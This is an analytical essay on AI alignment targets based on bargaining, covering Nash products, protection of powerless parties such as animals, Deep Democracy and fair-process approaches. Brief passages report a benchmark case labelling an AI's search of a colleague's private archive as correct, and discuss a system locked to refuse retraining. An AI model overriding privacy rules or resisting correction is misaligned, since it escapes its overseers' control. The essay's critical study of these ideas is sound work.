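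### From self-interest to equal weights

In the running example, C's share depends heavily on which part of the proposal the designer applies.

| Part of the proposal | What it draws on | C's share of 100 units |
|---|---|---|
| Each party must do better than its best outside option | Mutual advantage | 0 |
| Everyone affected negotiates, starting from no cooperation at all | Mutual advantage and impartiality | 13.3 |
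| The AI adds up everyone's welfare with equal weights | Impartiality | 33.3 |

The first row follows from the definition of a contract. Levine and colleagues require that each person expect to do better under the contract than with their best outside option, and they rule out deception, manipulation and coercion. But A and B can make a deal without C, so their best alternatives to a three-party contract are 60 and 40. If C gets anything, at least one of them gets less than that, so no contract under this definition includes C.

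The second row also specifies who negotiates. Ideally, everyone whom a decision might affect would take part. That includes a cow affected by the software that runs a dairy, even though the farmer doesn't need its agreement. The requirement is therefore impartial, at least in the weak sense that everyone counts for something. The proposal then measures mutual benefit by multiplying together each affected party's gain over a "non-cooperative baseline". If that means nobody cooperates with anybody, the parties start from 40, 20 and 0, and the formula gives C the 13.3 units that a trustee would have won. C gets nothing if the starting point is each party's "best outside option" instead, although the two terms seem to mean the same thing.

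As a shortcut, bargainers could agree in advance on how much each person's welfare should count, and the AI could then maximise the weighted total without simulating a negotiation each time. Levine and colleagues suggest that "a reasonable default might be to weight everyone's welfare equally", though the weights could vary with the system's purpose. The aggregation claim is true of this shortcut when the weights are equal. For example, if utility is the square root of the units each party receives, everyone gets a third, however strong A is.

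Equal weights probably don't approximate a bargain. The proposal adapts a theory of human moral thinking. Levine, Chater and colleagues illustrate that theory in *Resource-rational contractualism* with ten tokens worth $1 each to one person and $2 each to another. Maximizing the equally weighted sum of welfare gives all ten to the second person, for a total of $20. The Nash bargaining solution gives them five each, worth $5 and $10, because the first person would never agree to get nothing. A weighted sum can match this only with unequal weights.

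In the psychological theory, the weights depend partly on power. Levine and colleagues use bargaining to explain why people care more about some individuals than others, and suggest we may feel stronger obligations to people who are especially useful to us or who have many other potential partners. An AI designer who replaces these weights with equal ones needs a reason that self-interested bargaining doesn't provide.

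Equal weights might still be a sensible guess when an AI doesn't know who has leverage, especially since adding and multiplying rarely give different answers in everyday dilemmas. But everyone knows that a hen has no leverage, so if the AI gives the hen's welfare equal weight, it must be because the designer thinks the hen matters.

### Bystanders and losers

Counting everyone affected can also prevent the formula from distinguishing helpful options from useless ones. Suppose an AI is choosing a delivery route past three houses, and one resident already enjoys perfect quiet. No route can make her better off, so her gain is at most zero. Because the formula multiplies the residents' gains, a route that greatly helps the other two scores no better than one that helps nobody.

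Leaving her out of the product fixes this, but then the AI could ruin her quiet without affecting the score. To prevent that, it would also need a protective constraint against taking any route that made her worse off.

C's case is different because C can gain. The formula therefore treats C as indispensable, even though A and B don't need C.

Losses cause a worse problem, because multiplying two negative numbers gives a positive one. Suppose four people each gain 7 under one plan, while under another, two of them gain 10 and the other two lose 6. The first plan scores 2,401 and the second scores 3,600, so the formula ranks the plan that harms two people higher. Nash avoided this by considering only outcomes that leave nobody below the disagreement point. Levine and colleagues' printed formula omits that restriction, but their definition of a contract implies something like it.

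However, the definition requires only that people gain "in expectation", which isn't strict enough. Suppose an AI is unsure how two neighbours feel about a street party. It gives equal odds to both gaining 12 and both losing 10, so each has an expected gain of 1. Each would certainly gain 9 from a quieter event. The product for the party is 144 (12 × 12) if they like it and 100 (−10 × −10) if they hate it, for an average of 122. The quiet event scores only 81. To avoid choosing the party, the AI would have to rule out proposals with possible losses as well as those with expected losses.

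Ruling out every possible loss would give each affected being a veto, and nearly every decision that affects thousands of people carries a risk for at least one of them. A designer who allows some losses has to decide which ones are acceptable. Mutual advantage can't settle this, because the people who lose don't gain from the deal.

The formula for choosing a method has a problem with scale too. The AI is supposed to pick the method m that maximises

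E[(u_1 − d_1) × … × (u_N − d_N) − cost of m],

where E stands for the expected value and the gains are those from whatever arrangement the method selects. Changing the units of utility doesn't affect which arrangement has the largest product, but it does affect whether the product is worth the cost of finding it. If each person gains 0.5, the product is 0.25 for two people and about 0.001 for ten. If the same gains are called 2 instead, the products are 4 and 1,024. On the first scale the AI has less reason to think carefully when more people are affected, and on the second it has much more.

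Levine and colleagues present the formula as one of several ways to state their idea, and some of its flaws look fixable. Adding the logarithms of the gains would stop the units from affecting the choice of method. It would also exclude losses, since negative numbers have no real logarithms. But it wouldn't help with the resident who can't gain, because zero has no logarithm either.

### What the experiment measured

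Levine and colleagues also tested whether language models could trade accuracy against effort. They developed their prompts on 130 stories about a man called Hank, whose neighbour is away and can't be reached. A wealthy stranger offers Hank money to do something to the neighbour's property. In one hard case, Hank would get $1 million for replacing a single flower in the neighbour's flowerbed with a plastic one. In one easy case, he would get ten cents for pouring concrete down drains. The researchers labelled every hard case "yes", reasoning that the neighbour would have agreed (presumably for a share of the money), and every easy case "no".

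The main test used 240 cases about AI agents, half easy and half hard, which the researchers wrote with help from the model Gemini 2.5 Flash. In one hard case, an AI assistant needs a work email from the private archive of Chloe, a team member who is away on an urgent family trip. The email would save a product launch, a $1.2 million bonus pool and two years of job security for the whole team, including Chloe. According to the label, the assistant should retrieve the email, even though it knows a general rule against searching colleagues' private archives.

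The researchers tested four models from 2025 (DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, o3 and o4-mini) with four styles of prompt. They measured effort by counting tokens, the small pieces of text a model produces.

| Prompt | Tokens used | Accuracy on easy cases | Accuracy on hard cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give a yes or no answer | Very few | Nearly perfect | Noticeably lower |
| Apply the most obvious rules | Few | Nearly perfect | Low |
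| Simulate a negotiation | Most | Nearly perfect | Nearly perfect |
| Choose between rules and negotiation | In between | Nearly perfect | Between rules and negotiation |

Letting the model choose its method seemed to help the smallest model, o4-mini, the most. This is reasonable evidence that a prompt can get models to reserve extra computation for harder cases. However, the researchers say they need a wider range of cases and better evidence that the extra computation causes the gain in accuracy.

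The accuracy scores are weak evidence of whether the bargaining approach is morally right. The researchers labelled whatever produced mutual benefit as correct, then told the models in the negotiation condition to maximise mutual benefit and ignore other ideas about morality. A near-perfect score therefore means the models applied the researchers' standard correctly. The rule-following prompt could hardly do well on the hard cases, because their labels always favoured breaking a rule. A model could also have passed by comparing the sizes of the benefit and the harm, without simulating any bargain.

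The experiment also wasn't designed to test how AI treats the powerless. Hank's neighbour and Chloe are absent, but they aren't powerless in the way C is. Either could have refused if someone had contacted them, and both benefit from the deal in the imagined negotiation. One of the easy cases involves vulnerable third parties, patients whose genetic data an assistant could open to complete a footnote. But the story focuses on how this would damage the career of the researcher responsible for the file, and it describes no harm to the patients.

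A test of powerlessness would need cases where everyone who could refuse a deal gains from it and the harm falls on someone who couldn't refuse. For example, a laboratory's AI assistant might win a $1 million grant by approving cages that keep mice in pain. The negotiation prompt begins with an instruction to list everyone involved, so any protection for the mice would depend first on whether the model listed them, before any simulated bargaining began.

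Even if the model did list the mice, it is prompted to imagine "rational actors trying to maximize mutual benefit", who would look for a solution that was good for the mice. Self-interested people would have no reason to, so the prompt makes A and B more public-spirited than the definition of a contract requires.

### Where the theory of human judgement stops

The psychological theory behind the proposal has an easier task, because it is meant to explain how people make moral judgements and doesn't have to explain all of them. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out a view many of us hold, that people with little or no bargaining power still have basic rights. They also discuss a worker who accepts terrible pay and conditions for lack of any better option. The Nash solution predicts such a deal, and a simple bargaining theory gives no reason to object to it, but many people think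 it is wrong.

The theory doesn't settle who takes part in a bargain either. Parents may decide who will collect the children from school without giving the children a say. People also feel obligations to distant strangers and to infants, who have almost no bargaining power. Levine and colleagues think people's commitment to their own children probably comes from evolution favouring those who care for their kin, rather than from anything like an agreement.

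They suggest several ways to extend the theory to people who can't bargain. A shopkeeper may be polite to a tourist who will never return, because being polite to regular customers is good for business and it's easier to treat everyone the same. People may also help those who can't help them back, to look like good partners to those who can. Or people may judge by what they would agree to behind a veil of ignorance.

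A psychologist can leave infants and animals to another theory, but an AI system will affect them whether or not its target covers them. The shopkeeper's habit would be a particularly bad basis for protecting them, because an AI that protects hens only by applying a rule too broadly could stop protecting them once it reasons more carefully.

This could easily happen under the experiment's instructions for models to switch from rules to simulated bargaining when a situation was unusual and the stakes were at least moderate. A rule against cruelty would protect hens in ordinary cases, but the AI would reconsider the rule when breaking it could earn people a lot of money. If the simulated bargain included only those able to refuse, the hens would lose that protection. Requiring the bargain to include everyone affected could prevent this, but that requirement is the impartial part of the proposal.

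### What the commentators wanted to change

In June 2026, the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published 27 commentaries on the psychological theory, together with a response. Several of the commentaries deal with people and animals with little or no bargaining power.

Lloyd, the main advocate of a bargained AI target, argues in *Animals, future generations, and resource-rational contractualism* that resource-rational contractualism has trouble explaining more of ordinary people's moral judgements than its proponents admit, including judgements about animals and future generations. He also thinks they exaggerate how much trouble rival theories based on consequences or duties have.

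This criticism is compatible with his support for bargaining over AI's values, because a bargain can give people who care about animals some influence even if bargaining doesn't explain why they care. But the criticism counts against using a simulated bargain to predict what people think is right. If people condemn cruelty for reasons that have nothing to do with agreement, an AI that looks only for agreements could get their views on animals badly wrong.

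In *The missing moral content in contractarian models*, Rompikuntla and Shivnekar object that Levine and colleagues' theory doesn't distinguish contractarianism from contractualism. Levine and colleagues group the two deliberately, using "contractualist" for any theory that bases morality on some form of agreement. Rompikuntla and Shivnekar argue that this overlooks the moral standards people bring to bargaining. They think strategic self-interest can't explain people's judgements about unequal interactions without principles of fairness and justification. Their argument resembles the lost-rationale claim, although it concerns how people judge and not what would justify an AI target.

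The broad label "contractualism" causes the same difficulty in AI, because a designer can't learn from it how to treat C. Levine and colleagues cite Gauthier, Rawls and Scanlon among their inspirations, and all three could approve of some agreement between A and B, but they disagree about C. Gauthier excludes C, Rawls's theory helps only if somebody represents C, and Scanlon leaves room for a trustee.

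Gabriel and Franklin, who helped write the AI proposal, later suggested making it more impartial. In *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?*, they favour a version centred on impartial deliberation, which they think could identify principles for AI and guide its moral reasoning efficiently. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, which Franklin also co-wrote, similarly bases the authority of an AI's standards on "fair and impartial agreement". It adds that AI systems used to exercise power over people should act on standards that are legitimate as well as fair.

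Impartial deliberators would consider C's interests more fairly, but they would also question A's larger share. If they found no good reason for that share, we would have to abandon the Nash product with real fallbacks. The whole target would then rest on a moral theory, as the disguise claim holds, though the theory would be in plain view. That theory wouldn't have to be aggregative, since Scanlon's isn't.

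In *Altruism and normative bargaining*, Thorstad suggests that explaining altruistic behaviour may require more emphasis on what people would agree to under normative conditions, such as a veil of ignorance, rather than under their actual conditions. This could explain why A feels obliged to help C without being fond of C. But the explanation then depends much more on the conditions and less on the bargain, and those conditions need to be justified. Thorstad thinks that spelling out how people would reason under them raises important questions for future research.

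A more practical suggestion is to have a trustee negotiate for C. Radkani and Saxe, in *Delegation to legitimate authority as a resource rational mechanism*, argue that people save effort by delegating to legitimate representatives. But people who delegate usually have some authority to hand over. A cow can't appoint a trustee or dismiss a bad one, so the trustee's legitimacy has to come from somewhere else.

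The need to save effort doesn't favour bargaining over other moral theories either. In *What is Morality for?*, Lieder, Cheung and Maier point out that resource-rationality can be combined with other accounts of what morality is for, such as bringing about the best consequences overall. Levine and colleagues similarly accept that a utilitarian AI would also need rules and precedents, because it couldn't calculate everyone's welfare before each decision. Approximating the bargain faster won't help C if C has no place in it.

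In *Agreements and disagreements with resource-rational contractualism*, Levine, Chater and colleagues welcomed the commentaries for helping to clarify the theory's limits, and used them to revise it. Their response covers possible extensions, challenges and wider applications. These limits are a smaller problem for a theory of human judgement than for an AI target, because the theory can still explain a great deal without explaining why people care about hens.

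### Deep Democracy and the one per cent

Some proposals are more openly impartial. In *Deep Democracy as a promising target for positive AGI futures*, a forum post from August 2025, Tyler John proposes aligning AI to a process that responds to every person's whole set of values. This is the ideal he sees behind bargaining theory and quadratic voting, a system in which each extra vote on an issue uses more of a voter's credits than the last, so people save their votes for what they care about most. John says that democracy in this sense is basically equivalent to "enlightened preference utilitarianism", so he has more or less accepted the aggregation claim.

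John gives three reasons why someone might not align AI to their own values and might choose Deep Democracy as the next best thing. They may lack the power. They may think it would be wrong because it would be undemocratic and coercive. Or they may fear that if everyone tried it, the race to build AI first would destroy a lot of value. The second reason is moral, while the other two can appeal to self-interest.

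The people with the most power have the weakest self-interested reason to cooperate. John conceded in the discussion of the post that gambling on becoming a dictator could be worthwhile for them. Suppose a company has a 20 per cent chance of taking control, and values total control at 100 and Deep Democracy at 15. The gamble is worth 20, so the company prefers it. If the race for control would destroy a third of what the winner gets, the gamble is worth only about 13, and the company prefers Deep Democracy. The case for cooperation depends on how wasteful the race would be and on whether others would punish the company for trying to take control.

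A commenter asked what would happen if 1 per cent of people cared about wild animals' suffering, 49 per cent wanted to spread nature and the rest cared about neither. John replied that he favoured something like Nash bargaining, in which everyone rates each possible outcome from 1 to 10 and the outcome whose ratings have the highest product wins. He hoped for compromises such as spreading nature without sentient animals, or spreading it with measures to improve the animals' welfare.

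Suppose that one person in a group of a hundred cares about the animals, and rates nature as it is at 1 and nature with welfare measures at 10. The 49 nature lovers rate these options 10 and 9, and the other 50 people are indifferent. Adding the welfare measures multiplies the product of everyone's ratings by 10 because of the advocate, but also by 0.9 for each of the 49 nature lovers. That leaves the product at about 6 per cent of its original size, so the measures lose easily. They would win only if they lowered each nature lover's rating by less than about 0.46 points. If the ratings were added instead of multiplied, the limit would be about 0.18.

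The animals might do better if people bargained over all their values at once, as John recommends. Their advocate could give up something else the nature lovers wanted in exchange for the welfare measures. But how well the animals did would still depend on how much their advocate could offer and was willing to give up for them.

If the animals had their own ratings, five of them moving from 1 to 2 would be enough for the welfare measures to win. But John's definition covers every person, so animals and people not yet born influence the result only through those who care about them. Another commenter noted that anyone designing a democratic process always has to decide who takes part, and suggested redistributing wealth so that people without resources could have more influence through ordinary trade. This would help the poor, but it would help wild animals only if a trustee could spend the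 money for them.

### Better off than what?

The scale in this example has a hidden effect. If the ratings ran from 0 to 9, with everyone's scores one point lower, the advocate would rate nature as it is at 0. Its product would then be zero, and the welfare measures would win. Moving the scale by one point takes the advocate from having very little influence to having a veto. (A nature lover could veto the welfare measures in the same way by rating them 0.)

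Nash bargaining avoids arbitrary scales by measuring gains from a disagreement point, but someone still has to choose that point. One participant in the discussion, who had worked on a moral parliament that used Nash bargaining, found its results very sensitive to this choice, which they called the default. Anyone who is happy with the default can hold out for more. For example, people who think it wrong to create new lives have little reason to compromise if the default is no future at all, and people who like the present have the advantage if the default is that things continue as they are.

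The participant gave an example in which two groups with different worldviews have to choose between two plans. One group cares about suffering wherever it happens, while the other is concerned mainly with its own surroundings.

| Default | First plan's gains | Second plan's gains | Higher product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The status quo | 2 and 10 (product 20) | 4 and 6 (product 24) | Second plan |
| The worst possible outcome | 10,002 and 12 (product 120,024) | 10,004 and 8 (product 80,032) | First plan |

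The second plan is better under the worldview that gives weight to all suffering. Measured from the status quo, it doubles the gain from 2 to 4. Measured from the worst possible outcome, the same improvement is proportionally tiny, because a world full of suffering is so terrible by that worldview's standards that both plans are enormous gains. This baseline reduces the worldview's influence because there is so much suffering to prevent.

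This complicates the case for measuring everyone's gains from the same terrible state. When C is a party to the bargain, that baseline protects C by making C's lack of power irrelevant. But when C depends on people who care about C, the same baseline can weaken those people. A designer who wants to use it to protect animals has to count the animals themselves as parties.

Another possible default gives each worldview its own share of a budget to spend as it likes. The moral parliament started from this default, which seems fair and gives everyone something to fall back on. But each worldview could usually find an excellent use for its own money, so there were few compromises that they all preferred. A default of neutral zero produced more compromises, but many of the bargainers would rather have had their own share. With separate shares, animals and future people would get nothing unless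 they had a share of their own or some worldview chose to spend money on them.

John agreed that defaults were a problem, especially for large decisions involving many people, but said he hadn't thought about it much. He expected that a workable process would have to sacrifice someone, or one of the features he wanted. He cared more about the priority Nash's product gives to people who would otherwise do badly than about the rest of the bargaining set-up. But he recognised that if the result could leave some people below the disagreement point, it would no longer be rational for everyone to take part.

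## What would an AI target lose by being openly moral?

A designer could write in the target that leaving C with nothing would be wrong, instead of trying to derive C's 10 units from self-interest. A would still get 55 units and B would still get 35, even though an open appeal to morality seems to put at risk all three things a bargained target was supposed to provide: a reason for the parties to join, a reason for them to keep the agreement, and a justification that needs no shared moral premise.

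### Will the powerful still join?

Without an agreement, A would have 40 units, so A gains from the deal even if A thinks the reason for protecting C is nonsense. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* expresses a similar hope that people who can't agree on everything will still negotiate to avoid at least the worst outcomes from AI.

The parties will accept protection for the powerless only if each of them loses less from it than they gain from agreeing. It isn't enough for the total loss to be smaller than the total gain. Suppose C's protection takes 25 units, well below the surplus of 40, but the designer lets A keep 60 and takes all 25 from B. That leaves B with 15, so B would reject the deal and keep the 20 available without one. The burden of real protections is often uneven like this. A ban on a farming practice, for example, hurts farmers far more than anyone else. A could compensate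 B for staying, but somebody would have to arrange it.

The parties must also find it hard to leave C out, because they would get 60 and 40 if they could. One thing that might stop them is the risk of starting again. If A and B reject the protected deal and open new talks without C, the talks may collapse and leave them with their fallbacks. With a probability p of collapse, A can expect

60(1 − p) + 40p = 60 − 20p,

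which beats 55 only if p is below one in four. B's threshold is the same. So if new talks would fail more often than that, both should take the deal in front of them. Fear of conflict makes them more cautious still. If fighting would leave each side with only 10 units, they would get 50 each without C and 45 each with C's share, and a one-in-eight chance of collapse would be enough to deter them.

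Public anger could also protect C, but its effect depends on how much A and B together would lose by excluding C. Suppose excluding C would gain A and B 5 units each, but boycotts and resignations would take 8 units from A and none from B. A would be 3 units worse off, so A appears to have a good reason to protect C. But B could give A 4 of its 5 units, which would leave each of them 1 unit better off. As long as A and B can make such transfers, C is safe only if their combined loss from public anger would exceed 10 units, which is C's entire share. The more a designer reserves for C, the larger that loss has to be.

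Stating moral reasons openly might put some parties off. A government that denies that animals matter morally might give up 5 units to get a deal, but refuse to sign a document that describes those units as something it owes to animals. The designer can reduce this problem by asking the parties to accept only the terms, not the reasons for them.

### What would keep C's share in place?

Self-interest can stop A and B from cheating each other, but not from agreeing to drop C. An openly moral target therefore loses no safeguard that one whose morality is unspoken would have had. It does need something else to protect C, and the main candidates are law, technology and shared conviction.

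Law has the advantage that courts already enforce duties to people who can't enforce them themselves. *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law* (Boeglin, 2026) proposes a law-first approach to alignment and describes earlier writers as treating law as an umpire that calls foul on an AI system. That would help C, who can't call fouls. But no court can reliably make rival states obey, and even within one country somebody has to be able to bring C's case.

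Public support for that varies a lot with who C is. *Protecting Sentient Artificial Intelligence* reports a survey of 1,061 US adults on legal protection for AI that can feel pleasure or pain, and for eight other groups, including animals, the environment and people in the far future. Only about a third would grant such an AI legal personhood and standing (the right to bring a lawsuit) in at least some cases, fewer than for any other group. Respondents had to assume that the AI could feel, so doubt about whether it could doesn't fully explain their reluctance.

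Technical lock-in, in which the AI system itself refuses to drop C's share, could work without courts. But like any first stage that nobody can reopen, it would preserve the designer's mistakes. A designer might try to avoid this by letting people add beings to the protected list but never remove any, but each addition would use up some of the surplus, until A and B gained nothing from the arrangement. A lock also protects C only from people who can't retrain or replace the system, and A may own the computers it runs on. Current training methods also can't guarantee that a system will follow a rule in untested situations.

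Conviction has some experimental support. In Nautilus, Weidinger and Gabriel describe five studies, with 2,508 participants, of how people choose principles for AI behind Rawls's veil of ignorance. People who chose a principle without knowing how it would affect them were more likely to stand by it later, when they did know and had a selfish reason to change their minds. This is encouraging for B and for anyone else who might have turned out to be the loser. It is weaker evidence about C, because people may feel less bound by a principle when its losers are hens or people not yet born, whose place they could never have taken.

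These safeguards can add up. If A and B would lose the equivalent of 4 units getting a law repealed, 3 retraining the system and 5 enduring the public anger, the total of 12 is more than they would gain by dropping C, although no single obstacle would have stopped them. But the obstacles are likely to fail together. If the public stops caring about C, legislators will repeal the law more readily and engineers will be less inclined to object to the retraining.

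### Was the bargain ever neutral?

The biggest loss seems to be the promise of a justification without moral premises. How much is lost depends on whether a bargain was neutral to begin with.

Robinson (2023), in *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence*, imagines an "AI Decider" that makes decisions affecting people who disagree. Alice thinks the cinema is open and Bob thinks it is closed. One of them is right, so the AI can treat their opinions as evidence. Carla wants to go skiing and Dan wants to go snorkelling. Neither is mistaken, so the AI should look for a fair compromise. Moral disagreements are harder to classify. For example, Emma thinks she and Fred have a duty to give their holiday money to charity, and Fred thinks they don't. Robinson finds three quite different responses to such disagreements in the literature on AI.

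| Solution | How the AI uses the disagreement | What it might do with the holiday money |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | Largely ignores it and applies a moral theory or principle | Donate it all, if the theory requires that |
| Compromise | Feeds both views into a method for finding a fair outcome | Donate half |
| Epistemic | Treats both views as evidence about what is right | Donate it all, in case Emma is right |

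A protected bargain combines two of these. The division between A and B is a compromise solution, because it changes if A and B come to want different things. C's reserved share is a moral solution, because C would get the same 10 units even if A and B both decided that C didn't matter. Choosing the share behind a veil of ignorance wouldn't change this. Robinson counts the veil as a moral solution too, since what people would choose under idealised conditions may have nothing to do with what they actually believe.

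A designer could instead use an epistemic solution, which protects C because C might matter morally. The designer might think there is only a 10 per cent chance that C does. If C matters, leaving C out is a wrong of size 100. If C doesn't, taking 10 units from A and B for no reason is a wrong of size 5. The expected wrong is 10 from excluding C and 4.5 from protecting C, so the designer should protect C. Any probability above about 5 per cent would be enough. This has some appeal because the designer doesn't need to be confident in a theory that others reject. But the designer chose the 100 and the 5, and somebody who thought the two mistakes equally bad would protect C only if the probability were above 50 per cent.

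Robinson thinks none of these methods avoids contested moral choices. Her example is a rule requiring seat belts, which some people support because it saves lives and others oppose because it limits freedom. An AI might be unsure which side is right but certain that the two sides should compromise. But people can also disagree about whether to compromise, and then about how to settle that disagreement. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* likewise finds that disagreement extends to the norms for handling disagreement. Designers still have to give the AI some starting point, and Robinson calls the choices they can't avoid "morally risky design choices".

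The 60–40 deal also depends on a moral choice, because somebody decided that bargaining is the right way to settle what an AI should do. The target therefore wasn't perfectly neutral even before a designer added C's 10 units. Adding them does make the target more open to dispute, since people now have to accept both the bargain and the exception to it.

Robinson suggests choosing the method with the least moral risk, which depends on how likely a mistake is and how bad it would be. By that standard, leaving C out isn't obviously the cautious choice. Robinson doesn't draw this conclusion, and her paper sets aside the questions of whom to count and how much weight to give them. She assumes that the AI knows whom its decisions affect and weights them all equally, which settles most of C's case before any of the three solutions is applied.

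### Fair processes in place of a true theory

Some writers on AI accept moral premises openly but try to choose ones that respect disagreement. Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, argues that finding the true moral theory wouldn't solve the problem, because whoever found it would have no reliable way to convince everyone else by evidence and argument. Building the theory into a powerful AI would therefore mean imposing it on people with reasonable objections. In a passage that Robinson quotes, Gabriel asks instead whether there is "a fair way to decide what principles AI should align with".

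Gabriel considers several ways that people who disagree could choose principles for AI. They might look for principles that most traditions already support, and human rights are the most promising example. They might ask what everyone would choose behind a veil of ignorance, or they might deliberate and vote. All these methods start from the moral premise that people are free and equal, which Gauthier wanted to do without. But this premise concerns how to treat people who disagree, and it lets them keep disagreeing about God or the good life.

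Gabriel and Keeling, in *A Matter of Principle* (2025), use this idea to criticise two common targets, that AI should follow human intentions and that it should be helpful, honest and harmless. They argue that both are incomplete because they give too little guidance when an AI system deals with several parties in many different settings. An assistant that manages a dairy could be helpful to the farmer, the customers or the neighbours downstream, and "be helpful" doesn't settle which. Gabriel and Keeling also think that both targets have the wrong kind of justification, because neither gives enough weight to the need to justify an AI's actions to those it affects. They propose aligning AI with principles that come out of fair processes instead.

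An earlier work, *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), describes the claims that a user, a developer and society can each have on an assistant's behavior, which such principles have to sort out. Rules could set the proper scope of each claim, and the work suggests creating them through a fair process of social deliberation whose results people actively endorse.

A designer who applied this approach to the whole target would have to justify A's 55 units as well as C's 10, as with impartial deliberation. Gabriel goes further elsewhere, and is much closer to Rawls than to Nash, when he argues that in some settings AI has to support citizens' rights and promote fair outcomes, with particular attention to the worst-off.

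Fairness among people may still do little for C. The dairy assistant affects the cows more than anyone, but nobody can justify its behaviour to a cow. Someone would have to represent the cows in the process, and a list of users, developers and society doesn't clearly assign anyone that role.

### The same protection for different reasons

People who disagree about why C matters may still agree on what to do for C. Rawls called this kind of agreement an overlapping consensus, and *Artificial Minds, Human Disagreement* applies the idea to AI consciousness. Some people may come to believe an AI is conscious because they have grown attached to it, while others find the idea absurd. The paper argues that both groups could still agree on certain policies for AI systems through continuing deliberation.

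For example, three people might support a ban on training methods that make an AI system behave as if it were in pain. One thinks the system may be suffering. Another thinks it can't suffer, but that engineers who get used to ignoring screams will become callous. The third runs a company and doesn't want to sell a product that upsets its customers. The ban can pass without them agreeing on whether the system is conscious.

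It would be unwise to wait for that argument to end. *AI and Consciousness* lists prominent theorists, including the neuroscientist Anil Seth and the philosopher Ned Block, who think conscious AI is very far off if it is possible at all. It also cites a 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers, in which 25 per cent expected conscious AI within ten years and 70 per cent by 2100. *AI Consciousness Will Divide Society* argues that experts and the public are already split and that nobody should expect them to converge.

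An overlapping consensus would answer much of the worry about neutrality, because the designer wouldn't have to impose one reason on everybody. But it is fragile, because different reasons support different amounts of protection. Suppose people who care about suffering want at least 8 units for wild animals, people who believe God made humans stewards of nature will accept anything from 5 to 15, and hunters who want healthy herds will give up to 10. Any figure between 8 and 10 suits all three groups. If new research then shows that the animals suffer more than anyone thought, and the first group raises its minimum to 12, no figure will suit all three.

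Where people can't agree on a policy, *Artificial Minds, Human Disagreement* aims for compromises that give every party something. The parties are the people who disagree, and C isn't one of them. One side might win a rule that companies can't delete an AI companion without warning its user, while the other keeps the right to train AI systems however it likes. Both sides benefit, but if the systems in training suffer, the compromise does nothing for them. The paper also concedes that deliberation is slow and hard to sustain, which is a serious drawback if A and B are racing each other.

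### Can any procedure decide fairly who counts?

A sceptic can object that all these methods assume an answer to the question in dispute. A vote needs a list of voters, a bargain a list of bargainers, and a veil of ignorance a list of the individuals one might turn out to be. If people disagree about whether C belongs on the list, they can't settle it with a procedure that already includes or excludes C.

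*Artificial Persons* (Howells-Whitaker and Lazar, 2026) shows how deep this disagreement goes. Most people who write about the moral status of AI, for or against, assume it depends on sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar start instead from Rawls's later work, in which a person is someone with two "moral powers", a capacity for a sense of justice and a capacity for a conception of the good. They argue neither power requires sentience, so an AI system that felt nothing could in principle be a person and make valid claims on others. They don't think any current system has these powers, or that future systems will develop them unless somebody deliberately builds them in.

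The choice of test can reverse who gets protected.

| Test for who counts | A hen | A future AI with both moral powers and no feelings |
|---|---|---|
| Can it feel pleasure or pain? | Yes | No |
| Does it have Rawls's two moral powers? | No | Yes |
| Can it contribute to the surplus or threaten it? | No | Probably |

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue against adding sentience to Rawls's definition of a person, because Rawls meant the definition to avoid contested claims about the mind so that people with very different philosophies could accept it. They also oppose replacing it with a definition based on such a claim, which would impose a controversial doctrine on citizens who could reasonably reject it. They reject giving artificial persons the same rights as human persons, since the two would differ in what keeps them in existence and in why they cooperate. They tentatively favour accepting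 that artificial persons are possible and working out afresh what different kinds of persons would owe one another.

Their argument is strong against anyone who treats sentience as the neutral test. But Rawls's definition isn't neutral about the hen. It determines who counts as a full and equal member of society, and an animal can't qualify however much it suffers. Animals might be owed something on other grounds, as Howells-Whitaker and Lazar allow, but those grounds would need their own defence. They also remark that nobody really disputes pigs' sentience, and that "it doesn't do them much good".

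The sceptic is right that no procedure is neutral about who counts, and that includes the contribution requirement in the last row of the table. A designer who leaves the list to bargaining power has applied a test that most people would reject if someone stated it openly. Every list is contestable, so the designer has to defend one, and some are easier to defend than others. One reason to favour a generous list is that people can later remove a being that turns out to feel nothing, but they can't undo the suffering of one they wrongly left off.

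### Who chose the ten units?

If every version of the target contains contested moral choices, the developer still has to decide whether to state them openly. Calling the target "what everyone would agree to" makes it difficult to object to C's share, because objectors seem to be going back on their own agreement. They also can't tell who decided that C should get 10 units instead of 4 or 30, because the figure looks like the output of a calculation. The label also hides omissions, so if fish get nothing, they appear to have lost out in the bargaining when nobody had included them.

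*From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) makes a related argument about AI assistants that tell users what they want to hear. Drawing on Isaiah Berlin, Bernard Williams and the later Rawls, it argues that real conflicts of value should be visible in deliberation. When an assistant changes its position, the user should be able to tell whether it did so for a reason or to placate them. People who live under an AI target have at least as strong an interest in knowing which of its terms were negotiated and which came from somebody's moral judgement.

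A candid developer would publish the list of protected beings, the size of each protection, the reason for it and the names of those who chose it. The developer would also publish how much the protections reduce other parties' shares. In this example, it would tell A and B that they would have had 60 and 40 without C. People could then argue to those who chose the protections that wild animals need 15 units, or that 4 would be enough.

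Candour has a drawback for C. A party that believes 55 is the best it could have got may never ask for 60, but if it is told the truth, it knows exactly which clause to attack. However, A and B can work out what they gave up without being told, since governments and AI companies employ people to do this. A misleading label would therefore mostly fool the public, who are the most likely to defend C if they know that C's share is a choice somebody could reverse. The parties might also regard the agreement as tainted if they discovered the concealment, as Gauthier feared.

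C also needs other people to notice mistakes. If 10 units turn out to be too few to keep the animals alive, B can't be relied on to mention it and the animals can't complain. An outsider could spot the error only if the developer had said what the 10 units were for.
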